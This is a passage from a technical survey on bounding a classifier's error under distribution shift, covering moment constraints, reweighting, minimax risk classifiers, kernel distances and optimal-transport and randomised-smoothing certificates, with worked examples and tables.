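One remedy is to assume that no input becomes more than B times as common, so that q(x) ≤ Bp(x). Let h be any combination c₀ + c₁g₁ + … + c_kg_k, whether or not it lies above φ. Since φ ≤ h + (φ − h)₊ everywhere, and the average of the last term under Q is at most B times its average under P,

E_Q[φ] ≤ c₀ + c₁m₁ + … + c_km_k + B · E_P[(φ − h)₊].

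The function h may now fall below φ at some inputs, but this adds an amount to the bound that depends on how common those inputs are under P. A set of inputs with probability zero under P adds nothing, so if P has a density, the bound is zero for the classifier that errs only when the input is exactly 3. Setting h to zero gives the simplest version of the bound, B times the source error.

The bound is guaranteed to hold only if the cap is at least as large as the true largest ratio. A few averages can show that a cap is too low, but not that it is high enough. In the four-outcome example, the true largest ratio is 4, but the mean of 3 rules out only caps below 2.5, because no distribution within such a cap has a mean that high. At a cap of exactly 2.5, only one distribution fits. It gives kind 4 a probability of 0.25, so the bound for the classifier that errs on kind 4 would be 0.25, below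 its true target error of 0.40.

### Reweighting the source sample

Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, assume that P can produce every input that Q can, but set no numerical cap. They give each record in the source sample a weight and look for the weights that make the quantity of interest as large or as small as possible. For a classifier's error, with n labelled records, the upper bound is the solution to this problem:

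maximise (1/n) Σ wᵢφᵢ over weights wᵢ ≥ 0 with an average of 1,

subject to (1/n) Σ wᵢgⱼ(xᵢ) = mⱼ for every j.

This is a linear programme, and its majorant has to lie above φ only at the n sampled records. The weights can depend on the labels as well as the inputs, so the method doesn't need to assume covariate shift. It can also bound the error within a subgroup, such as women. That error is a ratio of two weighted sums, but rescaling the weights so that the denominator is 1 makes the problem linear again.

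With k known averages, the worst-case weights may be nonzero for only k + 1 records, so the bound can depend on a few unusual patients. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues avoid this by restricting how the weights vary. The loosest restriction in their experiments gives the same weight to all records with the same discrete characteristics. If the analyst knows which variables determine who enters the sample, a stricter restriction lets the weights depend only on those variables. In the four-outcome example, the loosest restriction gives one weight to each kind of input and reproduces the bounds in the table.

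The confidence intervals of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues are valid only asymptotically, so the result is not a strict certificate for a finite sample. In simulations where the true value was known, the estimated bounds always contained it. One set of simulations used US census data on employment and made the chance of entering the sample depend on citizenship and veteran status. The bounds narrowed as the researchers added population averages for income and race, and in some cases the estimate from the uncorrected sample fell outside them. When the weights depended only on the variables that determined selection, the upper and lower bounds were often close together.

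The paper also compares its bounds with those from a chi-squared ball around the source sample. In one version, the radius was the largest divergence that the known averages allow. The moment bounds were tighter in every setting, as expected, because a ball of that size contains every distribution with the known averages. The other version was a fairer test because its radius was the true divergence, which an analyst would not know. The moment bounds were still tighter in most settings.

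The method was then applied to more than five million medical claims from US patients with COVID-19, a sample that overrepresents people who seek care. The known averages were official hospitalisation totals for each racial group and infection estimates from blood surveys. After adjusting for age and existing illnesses, the bounds implied a higher risk of hospitalisation for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for white patients. This shows that the bounds can be informative on real data, but it doesn't test whether they are correct, because the true risks are unknown.

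### Sum-of-squares certificates

When polynomial inequalities describe both the possible inputs and the region where the classifier errs, a computer can search for a majorant together with a proof that it is valid. The proof uses the fact that a square is never negative.

Suppose the inputs can be any real number, with a mean of 3 and a second moment of 10, and the classifier errs whenever x is at least 3.5. Take

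h(x) = (x − 1)²/6.25.

This is a square, so it is at least 0 everywhere. Also,

h(x) − 1 = ((x − 3.5)² + 5(x − 3.5))/6.25,

which is at least 0 when x ≥ 3.5. So h is a majorant, and its average is (10 − 6 + 1)/6.25 = 0.80. This bound is tight, because a distribution with 80 per cent of its probability on 3.5 and 20 per cent on 1 has the required moments.

Jean Lasserre introduced a systematic version of this search in 2001. It proceeds in levels, each allowing squares of higher degree than the last. Each level is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that computers can solve reliably at moderate size. Every level gives a valid bound, and for bounded regions the bounds converge to the exact value under mild conditions.

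The programme becomes very large when the input has many values. With squares of quadratic polynomials, it contains a matrix with one row for each product of up to two input values, which would mean 4.7 million rows for a CIFAR-10 image. Polynomial conditions can also describe a network with the common activation max(0, z), but each activation adds another variable. The method therefore suits problems with a few variables better than large networks.

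### Minimax risk classifiers

A developer can also train a classifier to have the lowest possible error bound, instead of bounding the error of an existing one. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) considers every distribution over inputs and labels in which the average of each feature gⱼ lies within rⱼ of an estimate mⱼ. A *minimax risk classifier* is the rule with the smallest worst-case error over this set.

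Each feature usually combines a property of the input with one class. For a medical model, one feature could equal a patient's age if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The features have to include the labels because, if the analyst knew only averages of the inputs, every predicted label could be wrong, and no rule for two classes could have a worst-case error below 0.5.

For any given rule, the dual bound has the same form as before, with an extra charge for imprecise averages:

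c₀ + Σ cⱼmⱼ + Σ rⱼ|cⱼ|.

Training minimises this number over the rule and the coefficients jointly. The resulting rule scores each class with a weighted sum of the features, and sets the class's probability from the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. The rule may therefore choose between classes at random, according to these probabilities.

Let V be the minimised bound and mⱼ* the true averages where the classifier is used. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that

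error ≤ V + Σ (|mⱼ* − mⱼ| − rⱼ)|cⱼ|.

If every estimate is within its stated width of the truth, the sum is not positive and V is a valid bound. If some estimates are further off, the bound worsens in proportion to the excess. Under distribution shift, the mⱼ* are averages under Q, so estimates from the source data are enough only if the widths also cover the shift.

The bound still requires a search over every possible input. Mazuelas and colleagues instead search a sample of inputs and derive an allowance for the inputs they leave out. With their usual 2,000 features and all 48,842 records in the Adult income dataset, this allowance exceeds 11, although an error can never exceed 1. In their experiments, however, the bound computed from a random subset of records quickly approached the bound from the whole dataset.

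On ten small datasets, the bound differed from the measured error by around 0.05, or by around 0.1 for the deterministic version, which always picks the class with the highest probability. The deterministic version's error was within 0.01 of a standard support vector machine's on all ten. But these experiments used widths of only 0.3 standard errors. An interval that narrow contains the true average of a single feature less than a quarter of the time, so the bounds were approximate rather than guaranteed.

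### Larger datasets

The linear programme is hard to solve when there are many classes because it has one constraint for each training input and each non-empty set of classes. Ten classes give 1,023 constraints per input. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and repeatedly add the ones that the current solution violates most. They find the most violated constraint for each input by sorting the classes' scores, without checking every set. Their algorithm was about ten times as fast as earlier ones on datasets with many samples, and up to about a hundred times as fast on datasets with many classes.

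| Dataset | Classes | Computed worst-case error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| House16 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The training and test data came from the same dataset in each case, so the gaps are not due to distribution shift. On most of the image datasets, the feature averages are consistent with distributions that are much harder to classify than the real one. For example, a classifier can achieve an error of 0.01 using the features for cats and dogs, but the averages of those features alone guarantee only an error of at most 0.21.

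Even these figures are not strict guarantees. Bondugula and colleagues set each width to 0.01 standard deviations instead of choosing it for a stated level of confidence, and they searched only the training inputs. The computed value also applies to the randomised rule, but they describe the final classifier as choosing the class with the highest score. Whenever that deterministic classifier is wrong, the randomised rule gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the deterministic error can be up to twice the randomised one. For CIFAR-10, twice the computed value is more than 1.

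### Predicting the target's moments

If the target is next month's data, its averages can't be measured yet. Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022), in *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, predict them from how they have changed so far. For each feature and class, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, estimates the current average and how fast it is changing. The method then trains the classifier using intervals around the predicted averages, with widths based on the filter's estimated error.

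As before, if the predictions are within their widths, the true error at that time is at most the computed worst-case error. Over T predictions, the number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the bounds plus √(2T ln(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 predictions and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term is 245 mistakes, or about 2.4 percentage points of error.

Tracking each average separately greatly reduced the error on some datasets. On Shuttle, the deterministic classifier's error was 10.6 per cent with separate tracking and 70.4 per cent when all the averages had to adapt at the same rate. Álvarez and colleagues could compare the bounds with true error probabilities only on synthetic data, in which two groups of points moved around a circle. The bounds were close to the true errors on those data. A sudden change with no sign in the past data could still put the averages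 outside the ranges set by their widths.

In *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2025) extend the approach to sequences of related tasks, such as classifying faces at successive ages. They assume that changes between consecutive tasks are independent and average to zero. Data from neighbouring tasks can then improve the estimated averages when each task has fewer than 100 samples.

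### Designing a robust test

*Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (Magesh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies how to design the best test when a statistician sees one observation and must decide which of several sets, each defined by moments, contains its distribution. For a fixed test, solving one moment problem for each set gives the worst-case errors. The best test minimizes the average of these errors.

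In one example, a test uses a single outcome, which can be 0, 1 or 2, to classify the underlying distribution into one of two equally likely sets. The first set contains only the distribution with probabilities 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The second contains every distribution with a mean of at least 0.9. If the test returns "second set" on outcomes 1 and 2, it is wrong with probability 0.55 under the first set. Its error can also reach 0.55 under the second set, when outcome 0 has probability 0.55 and outcome 2 has probability 0.45. The test's worst-case error is therefore 0.55, higher than the 0.5 of a coin toss.

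The best test answers "first set" on 0, "second set" on 2, and tosses a coin on 1. The probability that it answers "second set" is half the outcome number, so its error depends only on the mean. The worst case is

½ × 0.425 + ½ × (1 − 0.45) = 0.4875.

No test has a lower worst-case error, because the second set contains the distribution with probabilities 0.425, 0.25 and 0.325, which is almost the same as the one in the first set.

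Peter Huber's classical approach to robust testing is to find one distribution in each set such that the pair is the hardest to tell apart at every threshold of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood-ratio test for that pair is then robust. Magesh and colleagues use the example to prove that moment sets may contain no such pair. In the example, the likelihood ratio for the closest pair is 1 on outcome 1, and the test is robust only if a fair coin toss decides the result for that outcome. Magesh and colleagues also prove that a best test and a matching set of worst distributions always exist in their setting, but finding them requires numerical optimisation.

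### When P and Q agree on the moments

An analyst with unlabelled data from Q can also check whether its moments match those of P. Suppose they match for every function in some class, such as polynomials up to a given degree. If two members of the class *sandwich* φ, so that l(x) ≤ φ(x) ≤ u(x) everywhere, then

E_Q[φ] ≤ E_Q[u] = E_P[u] ≤ E_P[φ] + E_P[u − l].

The target error exceeds the source error by at most E_P[u − l], the average gap between the two functions under P. The same argument in reverse gives a lower bound.

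In the four-outcome example, if a new target has the same mean and second moment as P, 2 and 5, the classifier that errs only on kind 4 has a target error between 0 and 0.167, compared with a source error of 0.10. These bounds are the target averages of (x − 1)(x − 3)/3 and (x − 1)(x − 2)/6, which lie below and above φ, respectively, on the four outcomes. If the target had only the same mean as P, the error could be as high as 0.333.

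This argument requires φ, which depends on the correct labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoid this requirement in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). Their learner receives labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q, and either returns a classifier or refuses. Any classifier it returns must, with high probability, have low error under Q. The learner must also return a classifier with high probability when the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q.

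In the simplest case, one rule f, with values 0 and 1, gives the correct labels under both P and Q. Suppose there exist polynomials l and u of degree k, which the learner need not know, such that l ≤ f ≤ u and E_P[(u − l)²] is small. The learner fits a polynomial r of degree k to the labelled source data, so r is close to f under P and therefore to l. The functions (r − l)² and (u − l)² are polynomials of degree 2k. If the moments of P and Q agree up to that degree, both functions have the same averages under Q as under P. Then r is close to l under Q, and l is close to f, so r predicts the target's labels well even though the learner has seen none of them.

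The method gives efficient algorithms for rules such as flat boundaries and decision trees when the source inputs are Gaussian or uniform over bit strings. If no single rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens as the error of the best available rule grows. The number of moments to check grows roughly as d^(2k) for d input values, so k has to be small.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues extended the theory to neural networks with numerical outputs in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025). Their guarantees cover networks whose activations cannot change too steeply, if extreme source inputs are rare enough. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid activations when the source data are bounded and meet a further condition. These theorems are about learning a network together with a test for shift,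 so they do not certify an arbitrary large network that is already trained.

### Kernel mean distance

Exact agreement is rare, so the analyst needs a measure of how far the averages differ over a whole class of functions. A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs. It defines a class of functions, built from weighted sums Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·), and a norm ‖f‖ with

‖f‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

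The *kernel mean distance* D, also known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between a function's averages under P and Q, over all functions in the class with norm at most 1. It has a simple formula:

D² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. An analyst can therefore estimate it from unlabelled samples without estimating either density.

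For any majorant u of φ in the class, the target error is at most

E_P[u] + ‖u‖ · D.

The simplest kernel for the four-outcome example equals 1 when the two outcomes are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, D² is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, which is 0.20, so D is 0.447. The norm of a function is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For the classifier that errs on kind 4, φ has norm 1, so the bound is 0.55. Subtracting 0.25 from φ doesn't change the difference between its averages under the two distributions, but it reduces the norm to 0.866 and the bound to 0.49. If Q is known exactly, the bound is 0.40.

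That kernel is useless for images, because two samples almost never contain the same image. A Gaussian kernel avoids this problem by treating nearby images as similar, but its class contains only smooth functions. A classifier's error jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary, so the analyst has to use a smooth majorant. If the majorant falls gradually from 1 to 0, it counts many correct answers near the boundary as errors. If it falls steeply, its norm, which multiplies D in the bound, is large. The bound is therefore most useful when few inputs lie near the boundary.

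Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are *characteristic*, meaning that D is zero only if P and Q are identical. Mazuelas and colleagues use random features from such kernels in a minimax risk classifier. They prove that, as the number of features grows, its worst-case error approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve, provided the averages are exact. This supports using many features, but it doesn't guarantee how tight the bound is with the few thousand that a computer can handle.

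The norm is also hard to interpret because it depends on the kernel and not on any familiar property of the classifier. Limiting how steeply the test functions can change gives a more intuitive class, and the largest difference in averages over that class is the Wasserstein distance.

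## Optimal-transport certificates and how they compare

A small change in the input to a smooth classifier changes its probability of error only slightly. Optimal-transport certificates use this fact to bound the target error by how far the inputs have moved. The target's inputs may all be new, as long as they are close to inputs from the source.

### The Wasserstein distance and its bound

A *coupling* turns P into Q by pairing each input X from P with an input Y from Q, possibly at random. For a chosen distance d between inputs, the *Wasserstein distance* W₁(P, Q) is the lowest average of d(X, Y) that any coupling achieves.

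In the four-outcome example, let the distance between two outcomes be the difference between their numbers. One plan moves 0.3 of the probability from outcome 1 to outcome 4, and 0.1 from outcome 2 to outcome 3. Its average distance is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. No plan has a smaller average distance, because the mean outcome number has to rise from 2 to 3, so W₁ = 1.

A function φ has *Lipschitz constant* L if |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for every pair of inputs. For any coupling,

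E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = E[φ(Y) − φ(X)] ≤ L · E[d(X, Y)],

and the cheapest coupling gives

E_Q[φ] ≤ E_P[φ] + L · W₁(P, Q).

Suppose the source error is 0.10 and L = 0.2, so the error probability differs by at most 0.2 between neighbouring kinds of input. The target error is then at most 0.30. With L = 1 the bound is 1.10, which is vacuous. Every function between 0 and 1 satisfies L = 1 in this example, so assuming it adds no information.

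Certificates of this kind usually set the distance between inputs with different correct labels to infinity, so each input keeps its label as it moves. A change in the class proportions then makes W₁ infinite, so the certificate doesn't cover label shift.

### Overlap or smoothness

Bounds based on the likelihood ratio require P and Q to overlap. Transport bounds replace this requirement with smoothness of the classifier, so either kind can fail completely where the other works well.

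Suppose every outcome in the example moves up by 0.1, so that the target produces 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. The two distributions now have no outcome in common, so their total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1, and any bound that uses only those distances is 1. But W₁ is 0.1, so with L = 0.2 the target error is at most 0.12.

Suppose instead that one input in a hundred moves from kind 1 to a new kind a thousand steps away. W₁ is then 10, and the transport bound is 2.10. The total variation is 0.01, which limits the target error to 0.11.

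Many distribution shifts only change how often familiar inputs occur, as in the four-outcome example. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore goes too far when it claims that out-of-distribution shifts have non-overlapping support by definition, and rejects divergences for that reason. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) more carefully describes f-divergences as effective when the support is fixed, and points out that a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over unseen inputs.

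The main difficulty with the transport bound is that it requires a Lipschitz constant. A deterministic classifier's error has no finite constant on continuous inputs, because it jumps at the decision boundary. A network that outputs graded scores does have one, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. A faster alternative is to multiply the layers' constants, but this assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true.

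*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compared this product with an estimate found by searching for the steepest change near the data. ResNet-110 is an ordinary network, while LiResNet is designed to keep every layer's constant small.

| Network and training noise | Estimate near the data | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, no noise | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
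| ResNet-110, σ = 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet, no noise | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Only the product is a guaranteed upper limit, because the search may miss the steepest point. For the ordinary network this limit is useless, even though training with noise made the network much smoother near the data.

### Combining the two kinds of information

An analyst who knows Q and has a Lipschitz constant L can use both in one linear programme. It maximises E_Q[φ] over functions φ that take values between 0 and 1, have the measured average under P, and change by at most L per unit of distance.

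With a source error of 0.10 and L = 0.2, the worst function in the example is (0, 1/30, 7/30, 13/30), and the bound is 0.25. This is lower than the 0.40 from the Neyman-Pearson lemma and the 0.30 from the transport bound. The Neyman-Pearson solution jumps from 0 to 1 between outcomes 3 and 4, which violates the smoothness constraint. A straight line of slope 0.2 would attain the transport bound, but with a source average of 0.10 it would equal −0.1 on outcome 1, and an error rate can't be negative.

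The proof that no function does worse takes one line. For any φ,

E_Q[φ] = 1.5 E_P[φ] − 0.5φ₁ + 0.25(φ₄ − φ₂).

The first term is 0.15, the second cannot be positive, and φ₄ − φ₂ is at most 0.4 because the two outcomes are two steps apart. The total is at most 0.25.

| L | Transport bound | Neyman-Pearson bound | All constraints together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
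| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For very smooth functions, the transport bound is already exact, and for L = 1, the smoothness constraint has no effect. Between these extremes, the combined bound is tighter than either bound alone.

### A Lipschitz constraint in randomised smoothing

Delattre and colleagues solve the continuous version of this problem for Gaussian smoothing. Let F be the base classifier's score for one class, which lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L. Let p be the average of F over noisy copies of the image x. They find how fast p can fall as x moves.

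Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the line of movement, in units of σ. By the gradient formula used earlier for smoothed classifiers, the average changes at the rate E[tF]/σ. As in Zhang and Frank's regression certificates, averaging over the perpendicular directions reduces the problem to one dimension, and it cannot make F steeper. The problem is then to

maximise E[t·y(t)] over functions y with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and average p, whose slope is at most Lσ.

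To solve it, the paper uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a method from optimal control that treats the slope as something to steer. The best y is a clipped ramp. It is 0 up to some point t₀, then rises in a straight line at the maximum slope, then stays at 1. The worst function in the four-outcome example has the same form, except that it runs out of outcomes before reaching 1. The largest possible rate of change is

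L · [Φ(t₀ + 1/(Lσ)) − Φ(t₀)],

where the average p determines t₀. As L grows, the ramp steepens into a jump and the formula becomes the ordinary one for smoothing without a Lipschitz constraint.

To get a certified radius, the paper divides Φ⁻¹(p) by the fastest rate at which Φ⁻¹ of the average can change within a ball around x. The ramp gives a slightly larger radius, which is the distance the noise must move before the ramp's average falls to one half. This happens when the noise is centred on the middle of the slope. The function remains a ramp as the noise moves along it, so its average falls at the maximum rate at every step, and no other function with the same p and L can reach one half sooner.

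For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values that Delattre and colleagues use for illustration, this gives:

| Average score at x | Lipschitz constant alone | Ordinary smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.21σ | 0.25σ | 0.30σ |
| 0.9 | 0.83σ | 1.28σ | 1.50σ |
| 0.99 | 1.02σ | 2.33σ | 2.69σ |

The gain is 15 to 20 per cent. It shrinks as σ grows, because heavy noise spreads over a distance much longer than the ramp, which makes the ramp almost indistinguishable from a jump.

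The paper's experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a LiResNet trained with noise of σ = 0.5. The adjusted accuracy was closer to the network's accuracy under a gradient-based attack than the ordinary certified accuracy was. This suggests that part of the usual gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from ignoring smoothness. But the adjusted figures are not certificates, because they rely on estimated constants and on the rate at x alone. The attack also did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and according to the paper, the reported accuracy under attack is probably slightly too high. With the guaranteed constant of 6 in place of 4, the radius at an average score of 0.9 would be 1.38σ, a gain of 8 per cent instead of 17.

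### Smoothing against a transport budget

Smoothing can also provide the smoothness the transport bound needs, for any network. Kumar and colleagues replace each input x with one random draw from a distribution S(x) around it, such as x plus Gaussian noise, and feed that draw to the network. The error probability at x is then φ̄(x), the average of φ under S(x).

For two inputs x and y, the averages φ̄(x) and φ̄(y) can differ by at most the total variation between S(x) and S(y), because φ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose this total variation is at most ψ(d(x, y)), where ψ is increasing and concave, meaning that its graph flattens as the distance grows. Take the cheapest coupling of P and Q. Then

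|E_Q[φ̄] − E_P[φ̄]| ≤ E[ψ(d(X, Y))] ≤ ψ(E[d(X, Y)]) = ψ(W₁).

The second inequality is Jensen's. The average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average, so an adversary cannot gain by dividing the budget unevenly.

The smoothing thus converts a distance between inputs into an overlap between noise distributions, and the likelihood-ratio methods take over from there. For Gaussian noise,

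ψ(r) = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

If W₁ = 0.5σ, accuracy can fall by at most 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197. If half the inputs move by σ and the rest stay where they are, the average distance moved is also 0.5σ, but accuracy can then fall by at most 0.191.

The transport bound is looser than it could be for some shifts because it uses only total variation. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input, and every input moves by 0.5σ, the Neyman-Pearson formula guarantees 78.3 per cent accuracy, while the transport bound guarantees 70.3 per cent. The transport bound must cover shifts that concentrate the movement on the most vulnerable inputs, and it requires only the average accuracy under P, not a separate measurement for each input.

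The method therefore takes little compute. Each prediction takes one pass through the network, and certifying a distribution from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed a similar number of samples for each image, although their certificate, unlike this one, guarantees individual predictions.

### Colour shifts, attacks and poisoned data

The distance can also measure colour shifts instead of pixel differences. Kumar and colleagues define a colour shift by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift (1, −1, 0) doubles the red values, halves the green ones, leaves the blue ones unchanged and then rescales the image so that its maximum value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest shift that turns one into the other, or infinite if none does, so two images can be close even when their pixel values differ greatly. Applying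 two shifts in succession is equivalent to applying their sum, so adding Gaussian noise to the three numbers gives the same ψ as before.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of a ResNet-110 was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of the same size. One comparison used colour noise with σ = 10, so an average shift of length 1, such as a doubling of the red values, can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Noise this heavy typically multiplies one channel by a thousand or more relative to another, so usually only one channel remains visible after rescaling. When the smoothing instead picks one colour channel at random, the certified accuracy is 87.1 per cent for colour shifts of any size.

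That figure is a strong guarantee because the classifier hardly uses colour, but it covers only distributions of recoloured source images. Hue changes behave similarly because noise that rotates the hue by a uniformly random angle hides any rotation. For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform on an interval of length b, so ψ(r) = r/b and the guarantee falls steadily with distance.

With ordinary pixel distance, the bound applies to adversarial attacks. W₁ is at most the average length of the perturbations, so the bound covers an adversary who leaves some images unchanged and perturbs others more. Kumar and colleagues simulated such an adversary, who attacks only the images whose classification a short perturbation can change. At the same average perturbation length, the smoothed model's certified accuracy was far above an undefended network's measured accuracy.

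They also applied the theorem to "unlearnable" data, which a publisher has perturbed so that models trained on them fail on clean images. If the perturbations are small, the clean and perturbed distributions are close, and a smoothed model must have similar accuracy on both. In the experiment, the two accuracies stayed similar even for large perturbations, but smoothing substantially reduced overall accuracy. The proof applies only to a weaker version of the attack, in which the publisher uses a fixed model to perturb each image independently.

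### The dual penalty for a known loss

A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point of a function, which may be far from any data. An analyst who knows φ can do better by solving the transport problem exactly. Let c(z, x) be the cost of moving x to z, which can be a distance or a squared distance, and let the target be any Q that a plan of average cost at most ρ can reach. The worst-case error is

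min over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E_P[φ_γ], where φ_γ(x) = max over z of (φ(z) − γc(z, x)).

The multiplier γ sets the penalty for moving a point, and φ_γ(x) is the largest value of φ(y) − γc(y, x) that an adversary can get by moving x to some point y. Any γ gives a valid bound, since φ(Y) ≤ γc(Y, X) + φ_γ(X) for every pair in a coupling.

Take the classifier in the four-outcome example that errs on all of kind 4 and no others, with the distance as the cost:

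| γ | Average of φ_γ under P | Bound for ρ = 0.2 | Bound for ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The exact answer for ρ = 1 is 0.667. The worst target moves all of kinds 2 and 3 to kind 4, which uses 0.8 of the allowed transport, and uses the remaining 0.2 to move a fifteenth of the population from kind 1 to kind 4. All the movement is upwards, so this target has a mean of 3, and 0.667 is also the bound for an analyst who knows only that mean.

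For a neural network, the maximum over z is hard to find. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for networks with the common activation max(0, t). They therefore use a smooth loss and a large penalty, equal to γ times half the squared distance. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant K and γ is greater than K, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards. The loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds reliably.

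A large penalty γ corresponds to a small budget ρ, so the method suits small or moderate shifts. Sinha and colleagues fix γ in advance, train the network on the perturbed inputs that the maximisation finds, and then certify every ρ with the same γ. This training required smooth activations and took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

A simple consequence of the dual shows what it gains over a global constant. Let G be the root-mean-square slope of the loss on the source data, and suppose the inputs move by a root-mean-square distance r. Bounding φ_γ with a quadratic and choosing the best γ gives

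target loss ≤ source loss + Gr + Kr²/2.

With a source loss of 0.10, G = 0.5, K = 2 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.16. If the steepest slope anywhere is 4, the Lipschitz bound is 0.50.

### Distributional certificates for smoothed classifiers

The dual also works for networks with non-smooth activations if Gaussian noise smooths the loss. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that for a loss between 0 and M, the gradient of the smoothed loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2M/σ². The argument behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives a sharper value, 0.48M/σ², because the loss that curves most after smoothing is M in the two tails beyond one standard deviation and 0 between them. A lower constant keeps the maximisation easy at a lower transport penalty, so the dual can handle larger shifts.

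Yang and colleagues measure the transport budget from the clean source to the *noisy* target, so the noise uses up part of it. They prove that the worst-case loss within a given budget is no higher with noise than without. This follows from how they measure the budget, since the noisy targets within it are a subset of all targets within it.

Their upper bound, as stated, can also fall below the true loss. Suppose the loss is 1 on every input and the cost is the squared distance in d dimensions. The formula then gives 1 + γ(ρ − σ²d), which is below 1 when ρ is less than σ²d. Some target distributions can be within such a budget if the source already contains similar noise, and their loss is still 1. Applying the duality of Sinha and colleagues to the smoothed loss, with distances measured between clean inputs, avoids the problem and keeps the benefit of smoothness. The paper's experiments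 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet measured accuracy under attack, so they are evidence for the training method but not for the certificate.

### Moment relaxations and independent samples

When the loss is a polynomial, or the maximum of several polynomials, semidefinite programming can replace the hard maximisation. *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) does this separately for each sampled input, replacing the search over points z with a search over lists of moments up to degree 2k that satisfy conditions every distribution's moments must meet. Some lists that belong to no distribution also meet these conditions, so the maximum can only rise and the bound remains valid.

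Their main result bounds the increase. Let r be the radius of the ball, and suppose the transport cost is the distance raised to an even power that is at least the degree of the loss. Then, at a fixed k, an optimal decision for the relaxed problem is within a constant times r of optimal for the original one. Earlier analyses needed k to grow with the required accuracy, which made the programmes exponentially large. The new gap is small when r is small, but the allowance for the shift is also roughly proportional to r, so the relaxation could still multiply that allowance. Under stronger conditions, the gap shrinks as r².

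The programmes are still very large for images, as they are in the sum-of-squares method. Zhang and Zhong tested the method on a regression problem and a production-planning problem.

Wasserstein bounds can also be loose when a loss depends on several independent draws from the same unknown distribution. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, give an example with two numbers and a loss of half their squared difference. The source distribution puts all its probability on 0, and the average squared movement of each number is at most ρ. If the numbers are independent, the average loss is their variance, which is at most ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball for the pair also includes dependent distributions in which the numbers move in opposite directions, and its worst case is 2ρ. The set of independent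 distributions is not convex, so the usual duality fails. Kharitenko and colleagues construct a sequence of convex problems whose bounds approach the true worst case when the loss is concave.

### Transport bounds for learning methods

The bound L·W₁ also appears in results about methods that choose a model from source data. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) bound the excess target loss, which is how much worse the chosen model does on the target than the best available one. For ordinary training, their bound is L·W₁(P, Q) plus terms that do not multiply the shift, and they show by example that the linear growth with W₁ is unavoidable.

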